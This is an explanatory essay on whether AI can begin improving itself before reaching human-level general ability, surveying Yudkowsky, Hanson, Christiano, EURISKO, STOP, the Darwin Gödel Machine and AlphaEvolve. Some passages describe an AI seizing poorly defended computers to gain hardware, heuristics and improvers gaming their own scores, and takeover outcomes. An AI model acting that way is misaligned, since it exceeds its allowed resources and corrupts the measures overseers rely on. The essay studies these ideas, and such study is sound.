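# Can AI start improving itself before it reaches human-level general ability?

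## Where was self-improvement expected to begin?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps produce better AI, which is then better at producing AI. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s. Most writers on the subject expect that past some threshold the process will sustain itself and take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They call this a takeoff, or a "foom" if it is very fast and happens inside one system or project. They disagree about where the threshold is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the process could start with a "seed AI", an initial system that might be much less able than its designers. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano did not expect a takeoff from a weak system.

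The question of whether AI can start improving itself before human level mixes three claims:

- AI contributes to its own improvement, for instance by writing some of the code for its successor.
- The contribution sustains an acceleration, so that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power.
- AI does the whole job without people.

One can hold while another fails. A compiler is a program that turns source code into machine code, and an optimizing compiler can process its own source code to make itself faster. In Yudkowsky's post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), such a compiler speeds up once, by perhaps 50%, and then stops improving, so it contributes to its own improvement but doesn't sustain it. A system could also do all the research and still improve more and more slowly, if each discovery were enough harder than the last. Forethought's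 *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* therefore assumes that AI fully automates AI development, then examines whether progress would accelerate.

"Human level" can also refer to either general ability or research ability. General ability is competence across the full range of intellectual tasks people do. Research ability is competence at making AI better, which includes coding and choosing and running experiments. Nearly every adult has human-level general ability, but very few could improve a leading AI system, so a machine with an average person's general ability might be useless as an AI researcher. Another machine could be excellent at code and experiments but very bad at much of what an office worker does in a day. If self-improvement began in a machine like that, it would begin before human-level general ability, though the machine's research ability would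 already be above human level.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002, published in a 2007 book), Yudkowsky compared the human programmer to a blind painter who works one pixel at a time, because people have a visual cortex for shapes but nothing equivalent for code. He proposed giving an AI a "codic modality", a perceptual system for code, and thought such an AI might surpass people at programming before it matched their general intelligence.

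Yudkowsky was much less willing to say this of research. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, another of the 2008 posts, he doubted that anyone could get humanlike performance at, say, biology research without a whole mind that could also learn many other jobs. He compared the alternative to a global economy that can manufacture toasters but not light bulbs. How early self-improvement could begin therefore depends a good deal on whether AI research is more like programming or more like biology. A fairly narrow system could start the loop if it's like programming, but if it's like biology, research ability and general ability arrive more or less together, which leaves little room for an early start.

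### The arithmetic of k

The threshold in Yudkowsky's argument is a number he borrowed from nuclear physics as a metaphor. In a chain reaction, the multiplication factor k is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron leads to. For AI, k would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

Suppose an engineer makes one improvement. It makes k more possible, each of those makes k more possible, and so on, which gives a total of

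1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), as long as k is below 1.

In the model, the total number of improvements approaches 2 when k = 0.5 and 10 when k = 0.9, but grows without limit when k is above 1. After fifty terms, a chain with k = 1.1 has produced about 1,160 improvements, while a chain with k = 0.9 has produced 9.95.

A loop with k below 1 can contribute a lot to progress without sustaining an acceleration. At k = 0.9, the AI turns every improvement that people make into ten, but progress soon stops if people stop making them.

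The speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. In Yudkowsky's nuclear example, a k of 1.0006 means each generation of neutrons is 0.06% larger than the one before, so doubling takes about 1,155 generations. Output can still double in a tenth of a second because neutron generations are so short. If one round of AI improvement took a month, the number of improvements per round would take about 96 years to double at the same k.

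The value of k depends on how good the system is at finding improvements, how much each one adds to that skill, how many good ones are left, and how much computing power the system has. A mediocre researcher could have k above 1 in a field with many easy improvements left, and a brilliant one could have k below 1 in a field with few left. The chain-reaction arithmetic therefore doesn't imply that k passes 1 when research skill reaches about human level, and anyone who claims this needs a separate argument about AI research.

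The model is crude because it treats all improvements as equal in size and holds k fixed. In practice, k would rise as the system got better and fall as the easy gains ran out. Yudkowsky used related mathematics to explain why a feedback loop changes the shape of a curve. A bond's returns grow in a straight line (y = mt) if you spend the interest, but exponentially (dy/dt = my) if you reinvest it. He also saw limits in this mathematics, and didn't think solving such equations would describe a real self-improving AI.

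### Thresholds at or above human level

The best-known early account of self-improvement dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But the argument depends only on the machine's skill at designing machines, so it would apply equally to a machine that surpassed people at nothing else. Good's condition would therefore be enough for an explosion, but a much weaker one might be too.

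Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, put the threshold at greater-than-human intelligence in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would, he argued, cause an "exponential runaway". The analogy compares minds with faster minds and gives little guidance about what a system weaker than a human could do to its own design.

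The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, offered a formula in place of a fixed bar:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Bostrom also defined a "crossover", the point after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from people's work on it. After crossover, each gain in the system's intelligence directly increases optimization power.

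As with k, the formula has no term for human level. Bostrom's diagram marks human level and puts crossover above it. In *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to that chapter for an online reading group, the curve passes human level, then crossover, then the combined capability of human civilization, then "strong superintelligence". The guide treats the curve as probably an example rather than a prediction. Still, in the diagram, a machine as able as a person gets most of its improvement from others.

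It makes sense to put crossover so high because it compares the system's own work with everyone else's combined, and one human-level machine adds roughly one researcher to a field of many. The reading-group guide illustrates this with Google. If Google made web search 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its work time. This feedback is real, but at that size it would take a very long time to have much effect.

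Crossover is different from self-sustaining growth. Suppose people add 10 units of ability a year to an AI, and the AI adds a tenth of its current level each year. At level 20, the AI contributes only 2 of the 12 units added that year, but if the people left, it would keep growing by 10% a year. Crossover comes only at level 100, where the AI's contribution equals the people's. So someone who accepts Bostrom's diagram could still hold that the loop sustains itself well before crossover, and perhaps before human level.

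### The seed AI argument

In a November 1999 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky defined a seed AI as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or could build new infrastructure for itself. *The Plan to Singularity*, another of his early texts, describes the system as "initially dumber than human".

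Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length study of how to make a self-improving AI benevolent, argues that a cautious forecaster should assume takeoff requires near human-equivalent intelligence, while a cautious safety engineer should assume that self-modifying systems "without general intelligence" can set off an open-ended build-up. He compares this to planning a toll bridge, where a cautious revenue estimate assumes half the expected traffic and a cautious engineering estimate assumes ten times the expected traffic. The assumption that the build-up can start without general intelligence is therefore a safety margin. He also thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, but that is a claim about how fast the process runs, not about how capable the system is when it begins.

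In the 2007 paper, Yudkowsky goes further. He denies that seed AI is a way around the problem of general intelligence, or that anyone can rely on bootstrapping from "an unintelligent core". He argues that self-improvement is useful only once the system has some intelligence to apply, and that the strong recursive kind appears after the system has significant general intelligence and a significant understanding of its own design. In a February 2002 mailing-list message, he guessed that 80% of the effort would go into building general intelligence, 10% into making it self-improving, and the rest into making it friendly. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Seed AI* describes a program that starts with "minimal intelligence" and evolves to human level over many iterations without human intervention, which is a bolder claim than the 2007 paper makes.

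The paper claims that an AI can improve on its programmers' work before it reaches full human equivalence. Yudkowsky describes a series of stages. In the first, the AI helps about as much as an ordinary compiler. Next, it improves a few of its own components without noticeably speeding up the project. Then it takes over a significant portion of the work, though the programmers' creativity still drives almost all the progress. In the last stage he lists, the AI and the programmers make roughly the same kind of improvements, but the programmers are better at it. Parity would come after that, followed later by a point of open-ended self-improvement, at which progress could continue without the programmers. He wrote that "we have no idea" where that point lies. He allowed that general cognition might not be required in theory, since natural selection had produced intelligence without it.

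The 2008 posts describe this in terms of k. In their account, researchers first use their own knowledge to improve a new AI, because it is "a baby" and would stall almost at once if it had to improve itself.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, researchers with only partial insight into what they are doing eventually build a mind that is "dumber than the researchers" but performs its lower-quality operations much faster, and this mind reaches k above 1. Speed can substitute for quality here, as it does for compilers, which beat most human programmers at low-level code by working through far more of it than a person would have the patience for. Yudkowsky also argued from evolution. Natural selection is a blind search with no insight, yet it went from early brains to human ones without any visible slowdown, which suggests to him that better mind designs don't get steeply harder to find on the way to human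 level. Hanson thought the brain-size comparisons behind this argument were far too weak to support the conclusion.

The post *Hard Takeoff* adds that a slowly self-improving AI could speed up sharply by getting more hardware. Yudkowsky imagines a fairly sophisticated AI running on a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that the changes it already has in mind will take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet or rents much more computing power. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it improve only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five. Each later improvement to the code would also run on ten thousand times as much hardware, making it more likely to lead to others, so k, the average number of further improvements each one triggers, would rise. He compares this to piling more uranium onto a reactor that isn't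 yet critical. He restricts the scenario to an AI that is already improving itself slowly and doesn't expect it of one that is "just stupid".

This step seems to me­rit more doubt than the rest.

A comment under *Superintelligence 6* points out that if extra hardware is cheap and helpful, a project close to human level would probably already be using a lot of it. A sudden gain from adding hardware therefore requires the project to have left available computing power unused.

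The last ingredient is insight into AI theory. Yudkowsky argued that to take over its own development completely, an AI must be able to rewrite the standard AI textbook as well as its own source code. He guessed that this ability would appear around the time the system approached human level in general, though he called the guess untrustworthy and said he had nothing better to go on. He expected "the real FOOM" at that point, but added that the AI might get there through a cascade that had started at a more primitive level. On his account, then, a system below human level might sustain its own improvement, but the fastest phase would require something close to human research ability.

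He argued that a chain of improvements fed back into itself should either stall or explode, because only exactly the right law of diminishing returns would produce steady progress on a human timescale. That's plausible for a system left alone, where the outcome depends on whether k is above or below 1. It's less convincing while people are still supplying improvements from outside. In the simple model, a rise in k from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.9 takes the multiplier on human work from 2 to 5 to 10, which would look like a fairly smooth acceleration and could last for years.

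Yudkowsky considered a weak start only one of several possibilities. When Hanson summarised his view as primitive AI fooming to sophisticated AI, he replied that this was "just one entry in the bestiary, albeit a major one". *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* lists three developments that his analysis allows. In one, a fast, dumb mind passes k = 1, which he calls the major nightmare scenario for the origin of an unfriendly AI. In another, researchers push an AI that can't really handle self-modification fairly smoothly up to average human capability, without a takeoff. He thought this less likely and conceded that it would count against him "to some degree". In the third, programmers with strong insight into intelligence deliberately build a mind that can modify itself with provable safety.

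He also named two outcomes that shouldn't happen if he was right. In the first, a self-modifying AI climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. In the second, programmers push a mostly non-self-modifying AI through human level to somewhat past the level of a very smart human, and see only a continued smooth increase.

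## Why did Hanson and Christiano expect no takeoff from a weak system?

Neither Hanson nor Christiano expected a weak system to improve itself until it was far ahead of everyone else, though both expected AI to help build better AI and thought economic growth could eventually become much faster than it is now. They disagreed with Yudkowsky on three questions that are often confused, which are how able a system has to be before this loop starts, how fast the loop then runs, and whether it stays inside one project. Hanson expected software emulations of human brains to come before other human-level AI. He thought an economy run by them might double in months or less, but he expected the gains to spread over many firms. Christiano expected AI to speed up research while it was still worse at research than people. He also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky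 Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the debate.

### Tools that improve tools

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. Hanson began with a business plan for an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. Its engineers use tool A to improve tool B, B to improve C, and C to improve A. The company plans to spend millions repeating this cycle. It plans to sell a few minor patents along the way but keep the main improvements to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

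Hanson asked what would convince an investor that a weak system had even a tiny chance of taking off by improving itself. Economies are full of feedback loops like this, and he thought that even the favourable ones usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including improving computers. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and email. He had the right idea very early, a skilled team and years to work on it. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had never made the team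 radically productive, even at improving tools.

Hanson doubted that a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds, or a single one, would not face the same problem.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, the human brain. Suppose Engelbart expected word processing to make writers 20% more productive, but only a tenth of the labour he hoped to save came from struggling with the typewriter. The rest came from thinking of good sentences and arguments, which computers of that time couldn't help with. Productivity would then rise by only 2%, and little of that gain would go into designing better computers. Yudkowsky wrote that things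 might have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

He also pointed out that a small team gets most of its technology from outside. If a team produces 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own productivity speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%.

Hanson thought Yudkowsky was defining recursion too narrowly. Many innovations let people change things they couldn't usefully change before, and he saw no reason to count only changes to mental architecture. Yudkowsky answered that the relevant gains are those people can reinvest in making still better tools, and that most office productivity gains aren't like that.

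Yudkowsky's explanation of Engelbart's failure is persuasive, but it also counts against takeoff from a weak AI. A system that can do only a small part of AI research leaves the rest to people, as the mouse did, so the project that owns it still depends on the outside world for most of its progress. Yudkowsky more or less accepted this, and expected a different result only if the tool was itself a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual work outsiders were doing. That could happen, but it requires a system with a fairly wide range of research abilities.

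### EURISKO

Participants in the debate also discussed EURISKO, a program that actually modified itself. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, built it around 1980. It worked with heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases". To design a fleet for the war game Traveller, for example, it used its heuristics to propose designs, tested the designs and kept the better ones.

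EURISKO could also apply its heuristics to one another. Lenat wrote them in a language called RLL, which let the program inspect and edit each one. For instance, it changed "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". The rules for changing heuristics were heuristics too, so the program could also change those. According to Lenat, most of the conceptual work went into finding a representation that the program could modify without constantly breaking it. Some of the changes were useless. One heuristic earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of those responsible for other heuristics' discoveries.

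EURISKO became Traveller champion without having played a human, and Lenat also used it to design circuits. But he helped by pruning its heuristics, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the Traveller win and the program 40%. Eventually the program stopped finding useful changes, and Lenat couldn't get it going again.

Yudkowsky thought EURISKO stalled because it made changes either blindly or by following simple rules. It lacked what he called insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. In his terms, its multiplication factor k was below 1.

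Lenat concluded that the program knew too little. He spent the following decades on Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge that his staff entered by hand. Hanson found Lenat's view plausible and used it to argue against Yudkowsky in a post, *I Heart Cyc*. If AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, then a system's overall design, or architecture, matters less than people think, and a takeoff that starts with one lab's clever new architecture is less likely.

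Language models have since lent some support to Lenat's view, because their abilities depend heavily on how much knowledge they have absorbed. But they learned it from ordinary text, whereas Hanson had expected AI to be able to use Cyc well before it could use random human writing. This weakens his case about locality, since one project with enough computing power can take in much of the world's written knowledge in a single training run. It doesn't strengthen the case for takeoff from a weak system. EURISKO had full access to its own rules, and that wasn't enough to keep it improving, whether it lacked insight or knowledge.

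In *What Core Argument?*, one of his last posts in the debate, Hanson made a more general objection to the mathematics of feedback. Real economies contain dozens of factors that speed one another up, yet they tend to grow at a steady exponential rate, with rare jumps to a faster one. Anyone who picks two of these factors and ignores diminishing returns can derive growth to infinity. He thought the real disagreement was about locality, meaning whether one small part of the world could outgrow all the rest. He still thought so years later. In a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he described recent machine-learning systems as gradually improving and fairly close to one another in ability. He found it implausible that being "better" had a "lumpy" essence that one system could acquire before the others.

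Hanson's case is strong against a weak system that has to do everything itself, but weaker against one that can copy the community's results and also do the work of thousands of its members, because that system can produce the small insights on its own.

### Christiano's argument from continuity

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and often almost as valuable, so if many people are trying, someone will build the worse version first. By the same reasoning, AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. By the time the great system arrives, mediocre ones will have sped up research across the field and found many of the easier improvements. The new system then has less left to gain, and its owner's competitors have systems nearly as good.

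Christiano thus accepts that AI below human level can contribute to AI research, and that AI improving AI will eventually lead to runaway growth. In 2022 he wrote that he expected k to pass 1 well before takeoff, with progress still slow by human standards but accelerating. He may therefore expect the loop to start as early as it does in some of Yudkowsky's scenarios. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expects it to run through the whole field, with people still doing much of the work.

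An example shows what he had in mind. Suppose human researchers add 100 units of progress a year, while AI adds 1 unit in the first year and doubles its contribution each year after that. The yearly totals are 101, 102, 104, 108, 116, 132, 164 and 228. AI overtakes people in the eighth year, when the total rises by 39%. But the total had already risen by 14% in the sixth year and 24% in the seventh, so anyone measuring the pace of research would have had several years' warning.

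If AI's contribution instead grows a hundredfold each year, from 0.01 to 1 to 100 to 10,000, the total goes from 100 to 101, then to 200, then to 10,100, which gives almost no warning. Both series are equally smooth on a logarithmic scale, so Christiano's conclusion depends on how fast AI's contribution is growing when it catches up with people's. In a September 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano proposed estimating this by finding how long AI's impact takes to double, and guessed about a year rather than weeks (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

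Even his version could end very quickly. He suggested that after AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, all the doublings after the first would fit into a year.

It also matters which jobs weak systems can do. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* divides the work of building the next AI into categories, each with its own S-shaped curve. AI is useless in a category at first, then becomes very productive, then runs out of gains. Weak systems can use up the gains only in the categories they can handle. If most of the valuable work needs a strong system, one that arrived later would still have plenty of gains left to find.

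### The doubling test

Christiano wanted a test that didn't depend on anyone's definition of intelligence. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in one year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so a four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19% a year instead of about 3%. In a fast takeoff, output would double in one year without that earlier four-year doubling.

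Christiano's prediction could fail even if AI improved gradually. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which the AI-driven part of the economy grows steadily but stays too small to notice until just before it becomes transformative. A comment on the same post considers a case where AI output is simply added to human output and triples every year. Total output first doubles in one year when AI output goes from equal to human output to three times as much. In the four years before that, AI output had grown from almost nothing to match human output. Together with ordinary human growth, that doubles the economy, so the prediction just about holds. But if AI output grew tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output. The economy would have grown by perhaps a quarter over the previous four years, and the prediction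 would fail.

Yudkowsky rejected the test for a different reason. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone, because regulation would keep useful AI out of most of the economy. If houses are illegal to build, he wrote, they will be illegal for AI to build too. He seems to be right that the test measures adoption at least as much as ability. The test is also very weak evidence of how capable a system must be to start the self-improvement loop, because AI could transform research for years before it showed up in economic statistics.

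### Machines that do nothing until the last part is in place

Yudkowsky's main reply to Christiano was that useful output can jump even when the underlying technology changes smoothly. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before the Flyer weren't aircraft that flew 80% slower. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was almost critical an hour before it went critical. In a later conversation with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky said that a self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations is "economically almost worthless".

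He thought self-improvement would work like this too, because a k of 0.999 and a k of 1.001 lead to hugely different results. But the gap becomes dramatic only after thousands of generations, and rounds of AI research are far slower than generations of neutrons. After the first hundred generations, a chain with k = 0.999 has produced about 95 improvements in total, and a chain with k = 1.001 about 105. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago also had warning of criticality, since the rising neutron counts let them predict which layer of the pile would bring it about. For a jump with little warning, one step would have to move k a long way, say from 0.5 to 2, or the generations would have to be very short.

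Yudkowsky also argued that continuous progress can still be fast. A mediocre self-improver may well come before a great one, but perhaps only a month or an hour before. Christiano asked why an AI's ability to make progress by itself would stay near zero and then rise suddenly, when every measure of ability he could think of improved gradually. Elsewhere in the 2021 exchange, he said that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work, particularly in large industries where many people have already looked for them. This is close to Hanson's point about thousands of small insights.

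Both sides had evidence from Go. Christiano estimated that programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points, a measure of playing strength, each year. DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounted to 16 years of progress in roughly five. After allowing for extra hardware and test methods that overstated its strength, he put it about ten years ahead of the trend. He attributed this to how little anyone had previously invested in Go, and expected AI research to attract far more money. But he conceded that if AI's ability to improve AI developed as AlphaZero had, the change "would happen extremely fast". AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also measures jumps in years of earlier progress. It describes large jumps as extremely rare across technologies and finds no convincing argument that AI is an exception,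 though it leaves the question open.

He also conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people could use AI to speed up research but refused to, or weren't allowed to, and then suddenly changed their minds. Mediocre systems would already have existed, but nobody would have used them to make the gains they allowed.

Yudkowsky's favourite example was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He said chimps have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but nowhere near 10% of our impact. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for science or technology, whereas AI developers try to make each system as useful as they can, so they won't leave a valuable ability undeveloped for long if it's easy to develop. Yudkowsky granted that this would change the curve of AI progress somewhat, but thought the example still proved that a small change in design can produce many abilities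 at once.

If systems below the threshold of general ability resemble chimps, they would make poor seed AIs because they would contribute almost nothing to AI research. The self-improvement loop would then begin only when a system crosses that threshold. Yudkowsky's 2021 argument therefore supports a sudden takeoff much better than it supports an early start. Christiano's gradual picture leaves more room for weak AI to improve AI, provided it does so alongside people. *Lossy self-improvement*, a more recent essay, similarly argues that self-improvement is real and that AI tools are already transforming research jobs, but that this doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

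### Chollet and Drexler

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a broader objection in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, so a better brain in the same surroundings soon runs into limits that it can't remove by thinking. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since scientists use its results to do more science. Yet in his view its progress has been roughly linear while the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Yudkowsky replied the same year that science has never had the crucial feedback, because its discoveries haven't given scientists better brains. Chollet's description suggests that progress depends on how fast research effort grows. If AI made that effort grow ten times faster, linear progress could become much steeper, at least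 until something else ran short.

Eric Drexler questioned whether there would be a single "self" to improve. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described AI development as tasks, such as preparing data, proposing designs and testing them, that separate specialised services could automate. The results would be used to build better services, so improvement would be recursive even though no system was rewriting itself. This could begin very early, because no service needs anything like general ability. The best reply is that research may not divide up so neatly. Choosing the next experiment often requires understanding why earlier ones failed, and a single system that had all of this information could outperform a collection of specialists. Even if Drexler is right about the structure, the services together might accelerate just as quickly as one self-improving agent.

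### What Soares kept of the original claim

By 2022 some critics were asking why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had spent so long on recursive self-improvement. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, and his colleague Rob Bensinger reply that the important conclusion was that sufficiently smart AI would rapidly improve until it far surpassed humans, not "expect seed AI". The institute had argued this at a time when many people denied that AI could get much beyond human level. Soares still believed it, but he now thought people might "fumble their way" to a general AI that could do extraordinary things before it had done much to improve itself.

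This drops the weak start from the core of the claim, though it had once been more than an illustration. A commenter pointed out that the Singularity Institute, as the organisation used to be called, had intended to build a seed AI. Soares and Bensinger say that seed AI was probably Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning took off. At the time, it seemed that researchers would have to understand intelligence to build it, and could then make something small and clean enough to work on itself. In the later discussion, Soares guessed that he or Yudkowsky had sometimes confused the threshold for self-improvement with others, such as whatever threshold humans crossed and chimps didn't. He thought self-improvement might come first in a particularly clean mind, but AI development didn't seem to be heading towards minds like that.

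## What have AI systems done to improve themselves and AI research?

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) gives an exact mathematical version of the clean kind of mind that Soares thought might improve itself first. The program it describes can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will help.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which can be quite poor, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code and the environment as far as the designers know it. The axioms also include a utility function, a formula for how well the machine is doing that counts the cost of computing time. The searcher looks for a piece of rewriting code together with a proof that

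expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of leaving the code as it is.

When it finds such a pair, it runs the code, which may replace the proof searcher too. If it kept its current code, it could still find a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that rewriting now is better than waiting.

This design doesn't require human-level ability at the start. If the machine could prove that a change would double the speed of its own proof searcher, it could make that change straight away. But finding the proof could take extremely long. The starting searcher tries proof-writing programs and gives less time to longer ones. Suppose these programs use 10 possible instructions, and the one that writes the needed proof is 30 instructions long. Under Schmidhuber's guarantee, the search could then take about 10³⁰ times as long as running that program directly. The search is still optimal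 by his definition, which ignores constant factors, however large.

Even with faster search, the machine would still have to ignore any improvement it can't prove, and most useful changes to a modern AI system can't be proven. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool that helps a coding system in one setup and confuses it in another, depending on how the model inside was trained. The only practical way to find out whether the tool helps is to try it.

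### Programs that test their changes

EURISKO had already modified itself by trial and error, until it ran out of useful changes. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) tried something similar with language models. They wrote a short program, the improver, which takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the highest-scoring one. Then they gave the improver its own source code to improve.

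Each new improver's score depended on how well its solutions did on a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the solution has to predict the labels of new strings. With OpenAI's GPT-4, the original improver scored 61%, and the average rose over the next one to three rounds of self-improvement. An improver from the fourth round of one run also beat the original on five problems that weren't used during self-improvement. It scored 75.1% on one type of logic problem, where the original scored 21.2%, but only 22.1% on an assignment problem, where the original scored 20.6%.

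With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same loop lowered the average score. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs produced an improvement of at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas, such as imitating natural selection, but wrote code that was too simple or wrong. Its problem was with improving the improver rather than with solving the puzzle, where it had started with a higher score than GPT-4 (65%), mainly because GPT-4 tended to write elaborate solutions that ran out of time.

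This is direct evidence of an ability threshold for one kind of self-improvement, and the threshold seems to have been well below human level. Zelikman and colleagues didn't think GPT-4's improvers were better than the ones experts build by hand. But the comparison covers only three models and one puzzle, and some GPT-3.5 runs did succeed, so the chance of success may rise gradually with ability rather than jump at a certain level. The experiment also ran for too few rounds to show whether k was above 1.

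The loop also depends on a score that the program can't raise without getting better at the task. In an early version, an improver returned its answers in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring code calculated an accuracy of over 1,000%. EURISKO had the same kind of weakness, which let one heuristic get credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

Zhang and colleagues ran a longer loop called the Darwin Gödel Machine. It starts with one coding agent, a language model plus the code that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins an archive with its score on a coding benchmark. Each round, the system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent can be picked, including weak ones. The line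 that led to the best agent included two drops in score.

After 80 rounds with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. The first agent had solved 20.0%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features were mostly sensible engineering, such as viewing only part of a file, or making several attempts and having a model pick the best.

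In a control experiment, the original agent wrote all the modifications, so the agents could get better while the one improving them stayed the same. The gains soon tapered off, which suggests that progress depended partly on improving the agent that wrote the modifications. The 50.0% is probably slightly too high, since Zhang and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose the best agent. But that agent's code also improved the results of a model that wasn't used in the search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code.

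STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the code around a fixed language model. After a run of about two weeks on SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine performed roughly as well as the best hand-built open-source agent, but worse than the best closed-source ones. Zhang and colleagues also kept the rules for choosing which earlier versions to build on fixed, so the system couldn't improve them.

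Its successors have mostly worked on such restrictions. One, Hyperagents, makes the procedure for generating improvements editable too, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive all its descendants are. That's a sensible change, because the agent with the best score now won't necessarily produce the best descendants. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem.

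### AlphaEvolve and the training of later models

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has made its own underlying model cheaper to train. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, an engineer gives the system a working program, marks the parts it may change, and writes an evaluator that automatically runs and scores any candidate program. The system picks earlier programs from a database and gives them, with their scores, to Google's Gemini 2.0 models, which propose edits. The evaluator scores the edited programs, and the system adds them to the database for later rounds.

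One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find a rule for splitting up large matrix multiplications in code used to train Gemini. With its rule, that code ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had designed, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the code had taken up only about 5% of training time. Yudkowsky had used the same arithmetic to explain why better word processors helped Engelbart so little.

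Another rule, for assigning jobs to machines, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise go to waste. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in Google's AI chips, though other design software independently found the same simplification. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that by May 2026, a circuit design from AlphaEvolve had gone into the next generation of those chips, and the payments company Klarna had used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

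AlphaEvolve contributed to its own development, though people still chose every target. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and said that each round of improvement took months.

AlphaEvolve beat the Google specialists' rule by trying thousands of candidates and discarding the bad ones without human review. Few people would have called Gemini 2.0, the model it used, a better engineer than those specialists. The system is close to the fast, lower-quality mind in Yudkowsky's scenario. This method works only where a program can score the results, which is possible in a lot of engineering but in much less of the work of deciding what to research.

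### AI as a research worker

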